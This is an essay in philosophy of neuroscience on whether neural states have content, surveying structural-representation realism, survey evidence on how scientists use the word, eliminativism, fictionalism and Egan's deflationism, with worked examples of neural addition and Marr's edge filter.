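In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin (2024) agrees that neuroscientists should be able to observe representations if these are working parts of the brain, but argues that they have not yet observed any of the kind that Piccinini and like-minded philosophers need. Those philosophers want to explain cognition by describing the brain's actual mechanisms. Content can feature in such an explanation only if it makes a causal difference, yet only vehicles seem to have effects. Structural representations, which represent things by sharing a structure with them, might solve this problem, because the vehicle's structure both has effects and helps determine what the vehicle represents.

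Facchin borrows an account of structural representation from Paweł Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions:

- **Structural similarity.** The vehicle has a structure that matches the structure of its target.
- **Action guidance.** The match helps the system to act on the target, so a better match makes success more likely.
- **Decouplability.** The vehicle can guide action even when the target is not affecting it. Someone in Buenos Aires can use a map of Tokyo to plan a trip.
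- **Error detection.** The system can find out that the vehicle is inaccurate, for instance because the actions it guides keep failing.

Facchin defines structural similarity in a deliberately undemanding way. Some parts of the vehicle must map one-to-one onto some parts of the target. There must also be a relation F between parts of the vehicle and a relation G between parts of the target such that

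F(v₁, v₂) → G(t₁, t₂),

where v₁ maps onto t₁ and v₂ onto t₂. This is weaker than an isomorphism because the arrow runs in only one direction and some parts can be left out. A map that used a single dot for both Paris and Rome would violate the one-to-one condition. A map that put Rome north of Paris would get the relation between them wrong.

Single neurons do not meet the requirement that parts of a representation stand for parts of what it represents, because their responses do not divide into parts in any obvious way. No neuroscientist thinks, for example, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a line and the next spike for the part beside it.

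Cortical maps look more promising as evidence of representations. In V1, for example, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. But Facchin doubts that this layout guides action. If someone moved the neurons without changing their connections or responses, the animal would presumably behave as before.

Facchin also cites a 2016 experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the part of rats' cortex that deals with touch. Rats learned faster when the connections followed the layout of the body map there, but all of them eventually did well. Thomson and Piccinini cite the same work for the opposite purpose, because scrambling the connections after a rat had learned to use them left it disoriented. The two findings are compatible because a rat that has learned to use certain signals depends on which cells carry which information, but not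 necessarily on where those cells are.

Place cells avoid the problem about layout because the relevant relation is that one cell tends to activate another, and changing this would change how the brain processes its inputs. Facchin objects that place cells do not map one-to-one onto places. They also respond to smells, touch, the timing of events and recognisable segments of an experience. Suppose one cell responds both to a corner of the box and to a smell. If its content is "this corner and this smell", the representation can be inaccurate even when the rat gets where it is going, so accuracy no longer goes with success. If its content is "this corner or this smell", the disjunction problem returns.

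This objection works only if we can discover what a cell maps onto by looking at what it responds to. A realist might deny that we can, since the points on a street map do not respond to anything. Facchin replies that neuroscientists used the cells' responses to find the supposed mapping. If that method is unreliable, they have not observed a mapping. This is a good reply to someone who claims to have observed structural representations, but it does not show that the hippocampus contains none.

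A realist could also say that the cell has the function of standing for the corner and responds to the smell for some other reason. Facchin considers a version of this reply taken from Dretske, in which a learning period fixes the function, and objects that brains never stop learning. Shea's account does not need learning to stop, since it relies only on the correlation that explains why the rat's behaviour succeeded. But Facchin's more general worry, that parts of the brain have multiple functions which depend on context, applies to Shea's account too.

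Some realists look for structure in the whole range of responses that a brain region can produce. If similar stimuli cause similar responses, the pattern of similarities among the responses matches the pattern among the stimuli. Facchin accepts that such matches exist, but denies that the responses could be parts of a single physical vehicle, because a region cannot produce them all at the same time.

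Shea, however, allows a structural representation to consist of several vehicles. Facchin thinks that such a collection is an abstract set and so cannot be a working part of a mechanism, but accepts that a single response might get its content from its place in a larger pattern. Much of the negative result therefore depends on Gładziejewski's account, which requires one vehicle to have the whole structure.

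### Why observation depends on theory

These philosophers could agree about everything the electrodes have recorded and still disagree about whether anyone has observed a representation. Drayson explains this by distinguishing stricter and looser senses of "observe". In the strictest sense, we observe only what we can perceive without instruments, so nobody has observed neural activity. A looser sense allows instruments such as a magnifying glass, whose output needs no interpretation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) does not qualify, because it measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. The colours in an fMRI image show how likely it is that activity occurred, not how strong it was.

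An electrode measures neural activity more directly, since it records changes in voltage across the membrane of a single neuron. Drayson accepts that this may count as observing neural activity. But not all neural activity represents something, and a researcher needs a theory of what representations are to pick out the activity that does. Drayson compares identifying representations this way to looking at puddles, which lets someone detect rain without observing it.

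If Thomson and Piccinini mean only that we can infer representations from the recordings and a good theory, they are back to the argument from success. Drayson does not deny that this argument might work. On this view, representations remain theoretical posits, though the experiments may well support the theories that posit them.

To classify the activity in MT as a representation, Thomson and Piccinini rely on teleosemantics, which is part of what eliminativists and deflationists dispute. One might object that all scientific observation relies on theory. Researchers needed Ohm's law, for example, to measure the voltage changes in a nerve fibre. But as Thomson and Piccinini point out when they mention this example, scientists had established Ohm's law independently of any dispute about neurons. A theory of content is not independent of the dispute about representations in this way.

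One argument for the existence of mental representations is that scientists can manipulate them, which might avoid the need for a theory. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that we can believe in electrons without believing any particular theory about them, because physicists use them as tools. Experimenters had sprayed electrons onto a niobium ball to change its charge, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, they are real". In 2022 Bence Nanay applied this idea to mental representations, citing experiments in which changing the size or position of an object altered how people reached for or gripped it. Drayson objects that these experimenters manipulated the object and only inferred that a representation had changed.

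Stimulating MT is a better example because the current acts directly on the cells. But someone who thinks the cells' activity has no content can still accept that stimulating them changes the monkey's choices. Drayson draws on a distinction between properties that instruments can detect and properties that we attribute only through a theoretical model. Instruments can detect firing rate, but we seem to attribute content only through a model. Similarly, a researcher could stimulate a place cell to show that its firing affects where the rat goes, but would still need a theory to conclude that the rat had misrepresented its position.

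### How scientists apply the word

Thomson and Piccinini also say that experimental neuroscientists have reached a consensus that signals of this kind are representations. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, ran survey experiments that bear on this claim. A total of 736 people completed the survey, and after exclusions the researchers analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

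Participants read short descriptions of studies in which researchers recorded the brain's response to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the response, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three of these ("represents", "is about" and "identifies") imply that the response stands for something. Two ("responds to" and "processes") are causal. The sixth is that the response "carries information" about the stimulus.

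| Study | What participants read | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | This made very little difference |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; the effect for neuroscientists was not significant |
| 3 | The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a wider network | There was no detectable effect on "represents" |
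| 4 | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that it had misrepresented the house |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists generally accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information". Their answers about "represents" clustered around "neither agree nor disagree" rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet in the survey, a very large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations.

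Favela and Machery conclude that many scientists are unsure what makes brain activity a representation. They think the concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. They recommend either reforming the concept or eliminating it, but do not say which would be better.

The results count against the idea that scientists readily call any reliable response a representation. But they do not show that scientists' concept is imprecise, because someone with a precise concept might choose the middle option too. For example, someone who thinks a representation must have a certain evolutionary function would need to know more than that a brain area responds to faces to decide whether it represents them.

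The third study does not fully deal with this problem. Baker notes in *Commentary on Favela and Machery* that the study concerns a part's causal role in a larger system, not the kind of function that teleological theories of content appeal to. Baker suggests comparing an area that contributes to a small process found in one species with an area that contributes to a large and evolutionarily old process. Baker favours reform, and would reserve the word "representation" for cases where there is good reason to speak of content that could be mistaken.

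Another reply, *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts that scientists have no clear way to tell which brain activity is a representation, but denies that a concept must sort things clearly to be useful to science. For example, engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, so asking them whether it is one would not reveal how the concept helps them. The reply recommends studying what scientists can predict or explain once they have described something as a representation.

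### What the notion is for

Richmond proposes that we first ask what the notion of representation helps scientists do. In Richmond's view, philosophers have tended to start with the wrong question. They notice that neuroscientists explain things by mentioning representations, assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to the brain, and then ask what that property is.

Richmond argues that describing brain states as representations helps neuroscientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer on a beach. If you treat its electrical signals as standing for 1s and 0s, you can use what you know about logic to work out how its circuits affect one another. Similarly, researchers use astronomy to understand the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of heavenly bodies. They describe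 its pin and slot in terms of the irregularity in the moon's motion that they model. Richmond thinks this is helpful whether or not the pin and slot really represent the moon.

Place cells fit this account well. Researchers can treat the cells' activity as standing for places and use the geometry of the rat's surroundings to predict how the cells will interact. Successful predictions would support the claim that the cells' causal structure matches the spatial model. Richmond calls the account realist, but it is not content realism, because it does not require the cells to have content independently of the model.

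A realist might ask why a spatial model fits the hippocampus so well. Perhaps evolution and learning shaped place cells to keep track of space, much as someone built the Antikythera mechanism to match the movements of the heavens. A deflationist can accept this explanation without agreeing that the cells' history gives them content.

Scientists' ascriptions of content are still not arbitrary. Researchers have debated whether place cells represent where an animal is or the direction in which it intends to move. Experiments can help to settle such questions by separating the two variables, as the memory experiments separated the spot from the eye movement. But they show only which variable the activity follows, which may not settle what it represents. For example, we know that frogs respond to BBs as well as flies, but philosophers still disagree about whether a BB makes R inaccurate.

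When a neuroscientist writes that a cell represents a place, this could mean that the cell's activity can be mistaken, regardless of anyone's interests, or only that the activity varies with the animal's position and the rest of the brain uses it. Many participants were reluctant to speak of misrepresentation, which suggests that we cannot simply assume the stronger meaning. Realists therefore need more than the word's popularity to establish that there is content, though eliminativists cannot conclude from its vagueness that there is none. As Favela and Machery acknowledge, biologists made progress in studying genes and viruses before they had precise definitions of either.

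## Denying content: eliminativism and fictionalism

Eliminativists and fictionalists agree that no neural state has content, so on both views a frog's R is neither accurate nor inaccurate about flies. They disagree about whether scientists should keep ascribing content to neural states. Eliminativists expect a finished science of the mind to stop, as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston once they decided it did not exist. Fictionalists want scientists to continue without believing that the states have content, just as astronomers who know that the sun does not rise still announce the time of sunrise.

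Eliminativism combines two claims, which Stephen Stich separates for beliefs and desires in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992). The weaker is that beliefs and desires will play no role in a mature science of behaviour, and the stronger is that they do not exist. Stich thinks it is far from clear how to get from the first to the second. Botany has no use for the category "weed", for example, but gardens still contain weeds. The same gap exists for neural content. Stich and Noam Chomsky argue mainly that science can do without content, while Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that much of the mind has none.

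### Stich: classifying states by their form

In 1978 Stich published an argument based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Imagine that a distant planet contains a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you. When you say "Eisenhower played golf", you are talking about the American president. When your duplicate says it, the duplicate is talking about some other statesman, so one of you could be right and the other wrong. As Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, later summarised it, the argument runs:

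1. Psychological explanations should mention only properties that depend on an organism's current internal physical state, which exact duplicates must share.
2. Exact duplicates can have beliefs with different contents.
3. So psychological explanations should not mention content.

Stich's examples are beliefs, but the argument also applies to neural states if their history helps to fix their content, as teleological theories hold. Suppose two frogs are exact duplicates, but one's ancestors lived on flies and the other's on small beetles. On some teleological theories, R means "fly" in one frog and "beetle" in the other. Yet both frogs snap when something small and dark goes by, and the same internal processes explain why.

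Some critics reject the first premise. To explain why a frog is well fed, for instance, we have to mention what its tongue brings back, which goes beyond the frog's internal state. Others, including Jerry Fodor, accept both premises but propose that psychology use "narrow content", which duplicates share. Narrow content does not determine when a belief is true, so it is not content in the sense of an accuracy condition. Stich leaves open whether it should be called content at all. The objection is that psychologists who sorted mental states by narrow content could not state many useful generalisations.

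Stich also distrusts content for an older reason, which comes from Quine. When we say what someone believes, we put ourselves in that person's place and choose words we might use there. Whether the words seem right depends on the speaker and the occasion. Stich accepts that this way of talking is important in everyday life but does not think it belongs in serious science.

Stich's alternative, the syntactic theory of the mind, classifies mental states by their form. Suppose two brain states regularly combine to cause a third, in a way that matches the logical step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A psychologist can assign these forms to the three states and use logic to predict what the brain will do next, without knowing what P is about. A state's form depends on how it interacts with other states, so nobody could discover it by examining that state in isolation. Stich expects that many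 of the states in such theories will not admit "any comfortable ascription of content".

The syntactic theory has trouble when people in different internal states do the same thing for what seems to be the same reason. One person sees flames, another smells smoke, a third hears someone shout "Fire!", and all three leave the building. The obvious explanation is that they all think there is a fire. A syntactic theory can give a single explanation for all three only if they end up in states of the same form, which is not guaranteed.

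It is also unclear how far the theory applies to V1. Stich grants that it does not fit comfortably with connectionist models, which explain cognition through networks of simple connected units. Cells in V1 look more like such units than like sentences, so an eliminativist would need another way to classify their activity by its causes and effects. Stich also officially draws only the weaker conclusion that beliefs and desires should be kept out of scientific psychology, which he says does not entail that they do not exist.

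### Chomsky: representations that are not of anything

Chomsky holds that theories of language and vision work without content, though he does not try to show that content is unscientific. In these theories, a "representation" is just a structure in the mind.

Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, traces this usage to a 1955 manuscript by Chomsky. Earlier linguists started from speech and used strings of symbols to represent its properties. Chomsky instead defined several levels of linguistic structure independently, each with its own symbols, and added rules that link one level to the next. For example, English has a single "p" at one level, which the rules convert into a "p" with a puff of air in "pill" and one without it in "spill". Chomsky still called these structures representations, but on Adger's reading they are no more about an utterance than two hydrogen atoms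 bonded to an oxygen atom are about water.

The philosopher Georges Rey disagrees. Brains respond only to local physical properties, and being a noun phrase does not seem to be one. Yet children hear noises as words and phrases. Rey concludes that their brains must represent noun phrases, even though noun phrases do not exist, much as people can think about Zeus. Content would then provide a "common coin" through which the grammar and the perceptual system could interact.

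Adger replies that noun phrases do exist. They are brain states, described at a level that leaves out the physiology, just as chemists describe bonds without mentioning quantum mechanics. On this view, the brain can have noun phrases without representing them. Adger limits this conclusion to the structures that linguists posit and does not deny that thoughts about Zeus have content.

This limit matters for V1. Chomsky's view suits grammar because there may be nothing outside the mind for a noun phrase to match or fail to match. The edges of objects, however, are outside the mind, and an animal that reaches for an edge where there is none will miss. Chomsky can still describe the visual structures without mentioning edges, but he would need to mention the animal's surroundings to explain why its reach succeeds or fails.

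### Hutto and Myin: covariation is not content

Hutto and Myin's *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) defends a radical form of enactivism, which explains cognition primarily through an organism's interactions with its environment. They argue that basic minds have no content and that only minds shaped by culture do. They challenge their opponents to solve what they call the Hard Problem of Content, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as the problem of accounting for truth, reference and accuracy in naturalistic terms.

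Their argument begins with the kind of information that tree rings carry about a tree's age, which is only a matter of covariation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolving Enactivism*, which reviews a later book by the same philosophers, identifies the gap between this kind of information and meaning as the basis of their position. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, likewise summarises the problem as the claim that covariation does not constitute content, even though it is naturalistically respectable. Set out in steps, the argument is:

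1. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. States involved in basic cognition covary with features of the surroundings.
3. Covarying with something is not the same as being accurate or inaccurate about it.
4. Nothing else in basic cognition turns covariation into content.
5. So basic cognition has no content.

Most realists accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, because they think that function supplies the accuracy conditions that covariation lacks. If R's function is to occur only when there is food at a certain location, the realist can define R as accurate when there is food there and inaccurate when there is not, without appealing to meaning or reference.

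Hutto and Myin can accept that R has this function and still deny that it has content. In *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, Parent (2024) describes them as cutting the "semantic middleman" out of teleological theories. Hutto and Myin use the history of a response to explain why the animal responds as it does, but do not derive a meaning from that history.

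Sweating shows why they might resist the further step. Its function is to occur when the body is too hot. If a drug makes a cold person sweat, something has gone wrong, but it would be odd to call the sweat inaccurate. A function can therefore set a standard for when something should occur without giving it content.

The realist can answer that R, unlike sweat, guides an action directed at something outside the frog and belongs to a family of states that correspond to different locations. These differences explain why it is more natural to speak of error in the frog's case. But Hutto and Myin could accept them and still ask why they amount to content. The realist has shown that R can be accurate if being accurate just means occurring in the right circumstances, but not if it means describing those circumstances, as a sentence does. If it means the latter, their argument depends on taking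 sentences as the standard, which creatures without language will unsurprisingly fail to meet.

As Neander points out, the failure of existing theories of content does not show that no theory could succeed, so the fourth step needs more support. Hutto and Myin do not deny that people who speak a language have thoughts that are true or false, so they also have to explain how minds with content could develop out of minds without it.

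Critics have also questioned how well examples of simple creatures or machines support the conclusion. Rodney Brooks built robots that move around a room by reacting to their sensors, without consulting an inner map. In the comments on the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Gualtiero Piccinini argues that even if these robots have cognitive capacities and no representations, little of interest follows about the central cases of cognition. Another commenter asks why we should credit the robots with cognitive capacities at all. If they do have such capacities, they are a counterexample to the claim that all cognition involves content, but that would not show that a rat finds its way home without content.

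### Accepting a claim without believing it

In *Mental Fictionalism*, Wallace introduces fictionalism to readers who find the arguments for eliminativism somewhat persuasive but the conclusion off-putting. A fictionalist neuroscientist would write "this cell represents the north corner", reason from the sentence and design experiments around it without thinking that it is literally true. This is what it means to accept a claim without believing it. A neuroscientist who believed the sentence would also think that the cell really has an accuracy condition.

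The philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe helps explain how a fiction can carry real information. Suppose a child pretends that the bubbles from a bubble machine are spaceships trying to escape. If a bubble pops, the ship is destroyed, and if it floats over the garden fence, the ship gets away. The ships are imaginary, but the child cannot simply decide how many escape. Someone who knows the rules and hears that three ships got away can conclude that three bubbles crossed the fence. In the same way, neuroscientists could learn something true about cells from a fiction about representations.

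Fictionalism can be a description of how scientists already use representational language or a proposal for how they should use it. Parent notes that the descriptive version is risky because it makes an empirical claim about what speakers are doing. Favela and Machery's survey does not settle whether that claim is true, because someone who agrees that a brain area represents faces might believe this or might accept it without believing it. The proposal avoids that risk, but it needs an argument that scientists would be better off with the fiction than with either the literal claim or no such claim.

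### Sprevak's problem

In *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, Sprevak (2013) sees two apparent advantages in fictionalism. The fictionalist seems not to need a naturalistic theory of content, and scientists can keep a useful way of talking. A fictionalist could write that R means "fly" in one paper and "small dark moving thing" in another without having to explain what makes either the true content. Sprevak does not endorse the view, however, and raises two objections to it.

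One objection to fictionalism is that fictional representations cannot explain what cognitive scientists need them to explain. Suppose a neuroscientist says that a rat turned left because its brain represented food on the left. If its brain represented nothing, a representation of food cannot be why the rat turned left, just as an imaginary key cannot open a door.

The argument from success makes this difficulty worse. According to this argument, we should believe that representations exist because explanations that use them succeed. A fictionalist who rejected all inferences of this kind would lose the reason to believe in much else that cognitive scientists posit. So the fictionalist has to explain why the inference fails for neural representations but works elsewhere in cognitive science.

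Sprevak's other objection is that fictionalists do not escape the problem of naturalising content. The problem might return because a game of make-believe needs rules that determine which real events count as which fictional ones. For neural representations, the rules would have to specify which facts about a frog make it correct, within the fiction, to write that R means "fly". If the rules refer only to natural facts and always give a definite answer, they look very much like the theory of content that realists have been trying to find. Unlike the realist, however, the fictionalist can let the rules depend on what scientists find convenient.

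### Predictive processing without representations

The philosopher Adrian Downey tried to meet Sprevak's challenge in 2018, using predictive processing as a test case. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, compares them with the signals that arrive and uses the errors to correct itself. Many versions of the theory say that the brain does so by approximating Bayes' theorem:

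P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H given the evidence. If you hear rustling in a hedge, a cat and a leopard might explain it equally well, so their likelihoods are similar. But cats are common in your street and leopards are not, so the cat has the higher posterior.

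This sounds like a theory about representations, since hypotheses and predictions are normally about something. Downey applies Ramsey's requirement that a representation must do a recognisably representational job, and that treating it as a representation must add to the explanation. Most of the resulting descriptions come from earlier work by Nico Orlandi.

| Term | What it seems to represent | Downey's description |
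|---|---|---|
| Prediction signal | What the level below will receive | A signal that travels down and affects activity at the next level |
| Error signal | That the prediction was wrong | A signal that travels up and affects activity at the next level |
| Prior and likelihood | How probable something is | Biases that make the brain more likely to settle into some patterns of activity than others |
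| Hypothesis with the highest posterior | What is out there, such as a cat | A state that puts the animal in direct contact with its surroundings |

The prediction and error signals pass only between neighbouring levels, so Downey treats them as relays, like Ramsey's firing pin. Downey argues that a bias need not represent anything by comparing it to the pump in a garden fountain, which keeps most of the water in the lower bowl. Nobody would explain this by saying that the pump represents where the water should be.

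Orlandi does not go as far as the last row of the table. Orlandi counts the winning hypothesis as a representation because it concerns distant things, can occur when they are absent and guides action. Downey replies that the hypothesis seems to concern distant things only if we assume that cognition takes place entirely inside the brain. Enactivists and followers of James Gibson reject this assumption and hold that the brain, body and environment together make up the mind. Downey adds that we should not assume that thought and planning require representations, because that is an empirical question.

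The last step is the least convincing. Direct contact may be a good description of a frog catching a fly in front of it, but it is harder to apply to the monkeys that looked towards a spot that had vanished up to 40 seconds earlier, because the spot was no longer there. Downey could reply that the spot left a trace in the brain that guides the monkeys' eyes, and that this trace is not a representation. But then the trace explains the behaviour, and the appeal to direct contact adds nothing.

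Downey accepts that some explanations in predictive processing need representational language, but treats that language as fiction. The rules of this fiction come from Arnon Levy's account of why biologists talk about information. There must be a sender and a receiver, changes in what is sent must affect the receiver, and some parts of the system must change while others stay the same.

Downey finds the same pattern at several levels of detail. One neuron sends chemical and electrical signals to another. On a larger scale, groups of neurons in deep layers send signals down to sensory areas, and groups in superficial layers send signals up. Predictive processing theorists then label the downward signals "predictions" and the upward ones "errors". On Downey's view, the labels let scientists follow the same causes without keeping track of every cell. When they do give the details, they tend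 to drop the representational language. For example, some researchers say the brain "encodes" the precision of its errors, but they explain how by describing receptors that adjust the strength of connections between cells.

One can value this simplification without being a fictionalist. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) sets aside whether neural representations exist and examines what neuroscientists gain by talking about them. Everything in the brain connects with so much else that a full causal explanation of any one event would be unmanageable. Describing activity as a representation helps researchers pick out the causes that matter most for explaining cognition.

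In reply to Sprevak, Downey compares two explanations of why representational models succeed. The first is that the brain really is a machine that represents probabilities, and the second is that it only works like one in certain important respects. Downey admits that the first is simpler but argues that the second is better overall, because the main parts of the theory do not require representations and because it avoids the unsolved problem of what gives brain states content. Fictionalists can therefore still use inference to the best explanation, and disagree with realists only about which explanation is best.

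This is the right kind of answer, because it gives a reason to doubt neural representations that does not count equally against neurons or neurotransmitters. But it depends on how the brain is supposed to work like a representing machine. If the similarity includes having states whose function is to correlate with distant things, and which cause the animal to make mistakes when those things are absent, many realists would say that having such states just is representing. If it includes only causes and effects inside the brain, it is hard to see why a model that mentions cats and leopards should predict the animal's behavior.

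Fictionalism would also affect research. Downey concludes that scientists need not look for the parts of the brain that correspond to the representational terms in their models. Andy Clark, one of the main defenders of predictive processing, thinks the theory would fail as an empirical account if nobody found such parts. Downey's policy protects the models from that failure, but it could also remove one way for scientists to discover that a model is wrong.

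### Parent: why eliminativists need a fiction

Parent argues that eliminativists should become fictionalists, but is undecided about whether our talk of the mind is best treated as fiction. This eliminativism denies mental content of every kind, including the content of beliefs, so it goes much further than denying content to neural states.

A well-known objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. If nothing has content, the sentence "nothing has content" seemingly cannot be true, because it does not represent anything. Eliminativists can reply with a deflationary theory of truth, which is separate from deflationism about content. On this theory, calling the sentence "snow is white" true is just another way of asserting that snow is white, so a sentence does not need to represent anything to be true.

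Paul Boghossian pointed out a further difficulty in 1990. Eliminativists usually want to say that neuroscience describes what is really going on and that everyday psychology does not. But if the deflationary theory of truth is correct, "that comedian is funny" can be true in just the same way as a sentence about synapses, so neuroscience has no special status.

Parent proposes that eliminativists reinterpret mental language in the way we might read "Santa Claus wears a red suit" as "according to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Let F be a list of sentences that make up the psychological fiction, and let F ⊢ "p" mean that "p" can be formally derived from F. Where we cannot in practice do without mental language, the rule for a sentence about the mind is:

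"Some actions are caused by beliefs" is true if and only if F ⊢ "Some actions are caused by beliefs".

Sentences about neurochemistry keep the ordinary rule:

"GABA is present at the synapse" is true if and only if GABA is present at the synapse.

(GABA is a chemical that carries signals between neurons.) The eliminativist can now affirm both sentences while holding that one is true because of what is at the synapse and the other because of what follows from a story. But the eliminativist cannot then say that neuroscience represents reality in any stronger sense, since this would bring back the content they deny.

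Parent thinks this also answers the complaint that fictionalism is parasitic on cognitive science because it leaves a future theory to replace the notion of meaning and contributes nothing itself. In Parent's view, the fiction contributes a way to mark the difference between psychology and neuroscience. However, an eliminativist who affirms the sentence about GABA and denies the one about beliefs has already marked a difference. Only someone who wants to go on saying that beliefs cause actions needs the special rule. So the argument shows how an eliminativist can keep everyday psychology, but it gives little reason to keep it beyond its usefulness.

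Someone who denies content only to neural states does not face the charge of self-refutation, because the sentences of neuroscience can still mean something to the people who write them. For this more modest view, Parent's proposal is mainly useful as a model of how the fiction might work. F could include the principle that a cell which fires mainly in one place represents that place. Together with real recordings from a rat, this would allow a scientist to derive "this cell represents the north corner". The recordings would then constrain the fiction, as the bubbles constrain the child's game. (A fiction also seems to need minds to make it up, an objection that Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, tries to answer.)

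### What has to take the place of content

Suppose an experimenter moves the landmarks around a box, so that a rat's place cells fire in the wrong corner and the rat walks away from the food. A realist says the rat's brain misrepresented where it was. An eliminativist can describe where the cells usually fire, how their firing guides the rat and why they fired somewhere else this time. That may be enough to explain where the rat went. But to say that anything went wrong, the eliminativist also needs a standard, such as the cells' function or the fact that similar firing led to food in the past. The more closely this standard resembles an accuracy condition, the less the two views differ.

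The fictionalist can keep the sentence about misrepresentation, but needs the same facts about the cells, the landmarks and the rat's past to explain why the sentence is so useful. Without those facts, it would be a coincidence that a false story about the rat's brain predicts which way the rat will turn.

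## Deflationism: real computations, content as a gloss

In Frances Egan's deflationism, the scientific theory includes a description of what a rat's brain computes and the facts about the rat's cells, surroundings and past. Egan thinks this theory can explain both the rat's successes and its failures. She treats talk of what the cells represent as only a gloss on the theory.

### Three claims about content

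Egan sums up the view in three claims:

1. Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special, substantive relation between the state and what it is about.
2. Content is not an essential property of a mental state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always have pragmatic reasons for attributing content to mental states. They do it to describe, for some purpose, features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

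The first claim is that we should not look for a natural relation that fixes what a state represents. This is compatible with cells in V1 being related to edges. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that describing such relations is an essential part of the theory, and calls the things that neural activity responds to "objective determinants of content". These things limit what a scientist can reasonably say the cells represent, but they do not settle it.

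Whether a property is essential depends on how we sort things. The letters g-i-f-t spell a word for a present in English and a word for poison in German. We can count this as one word with two meanings if we sort words by spelling, or as two words if we sort them by meaning. Egan thinks that computational theorists sort brain states by form and causal role, which is like sorting words by spelling. Jerry Fodor held instead that a state with a different content would be a different type of state. Egan uses the term "hyper representationalism" for Fodor's view combined with the demand that a natural relation fix a state's content.

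Content ascriptions can be "pragmatic", in the third claim's sense, without being arbitrary. A theorist who says that some cells represent edges has to show that the system uses their firing in a way that helps the animal see. If the cells responded to edges but nothing else in the brain used their firing, the ascription would be unjustified. The theorist's purposes matter when several contents pass this test, as "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" do for the frog's R.

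### How a physical system can add

Egan's account of computation is meant to show how a brain can really compute even if content depends on our purposes. The worry is that computation might then depend on our purposes too, since computers seem to work on symbols that stand for numbers. Her example is a system that adds.

Suppose that two groups of neurons provide the inputs to such a system and a third group provides the output. The neurons can fire at any rate, but small differences in rate do not matter to what happens next. We can therefore sort the rates into bands and treat each band as a single vehicle:

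| Firing rate (spikes per second) | Vehicle | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | A | 2 |
| 25 to 35 | B | 3 |
| 45 to 55 | C | 5 |

Egan calls the step from the first column to the second the "realization function", because it specifies which physical states realise each vehicle. The step from the second column to the third is the "interpretation function", which assigns a number to each vehicle. Suppose the input groups fire at 21 and 28 spikes per second, and this causes the output group to fire at 52. The inputs belong to A and B and the output belongs to C, so under the two mappings 2 and 3 give 5. The rates themselves do not need to add up (21 and 28 make 49), because the mappings depend only on the band each rate falls into.

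A single case does not show that the system adds. If it multiplied its inputs and subtracted 1, it would also give 5 for 2 and 3. But it would give 3 for 1 and 4, where an adder gives 5. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, therefore states Egan's condition for all the arguments and values of the function. For the adder, the condition is that whenever the system is in states s₁ and s₂, they cause it to go into a state s₃ such that

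f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂),

where f_I is the interpretation function. The numbers do not cause anything. The firing of the input groups causes the firing of the output group, and the arithmetic is a compact way of describing which inputs cause which outputs.

Egan therefore regards vehicles as no less real than genes. Biologists identify genes by grouping chemical structures according to their power to produce proteins, leaving out much of the chemistry. The realization function likewise groups neural states by what they do, leaving out much of the physiology. A vehicle can be a separate symbol or a pattern of activity spread across a network.

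The philosopher Mohan Matthen objected that neural networks are too noisy to compute any exact function. Egan (2014), in *Explaining representation*, replied that hand calculators are noisy as well, and that every physical system computes a function only under idealisation. We say that calculators add, for example, although none can add numbers of unlimited size. Egan accepts that a computational model would be false if no structure in the brain could compute the proposed function, even allowing for noise.

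### How a filter finds an edge

A more realistic example is Marr's filter. Mathematicians call its combination of a blur and second derivatives the Laplacian of a Gaussian. A simplified version needs only a single row of eight light readings and some arithmetic. The light is dim at the first four points and bright at the other four:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
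| Light reading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

To smooth the row, we replace each reading with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. (At the ends, we assume that the row continues unchanged.) At position 4 this gives

¼ × 10 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 50 = 20.

The second difference, the discrete counterpart of the second derivative, is the sum of the smoothed values of a point's two neighbours minus twice the point's own smoothed value. At position 4 it is 10 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 10, and at position 5 it is 20 + 50 − 2 × 40 = −10. The output changes from positive to negative between these positions, where the light changes from dim to bright. Marr calls such a point a zero-crossing.

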